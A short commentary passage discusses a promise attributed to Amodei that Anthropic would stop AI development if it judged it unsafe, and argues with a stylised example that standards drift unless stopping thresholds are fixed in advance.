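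In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He believes AI can be built safely, but promises that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". In his comments on the essay, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects to recognise when to stop.

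When the invented developer counts the harm as 500, it values broad deployment at 20 despite a 2% risk, so it sees no reason to stop. By its original standard, it should already have held back. If the company promises to stop when it no longer believes it can proceed safely, it will apply whatever standard of safety it has come to accept by then. To protect itself against drift, it would have to write down now which results would make it stop. Anthropic found such thresholds ambiguous when it tried them, but it could decide in advance to treat an unclear result as a reason to stop.
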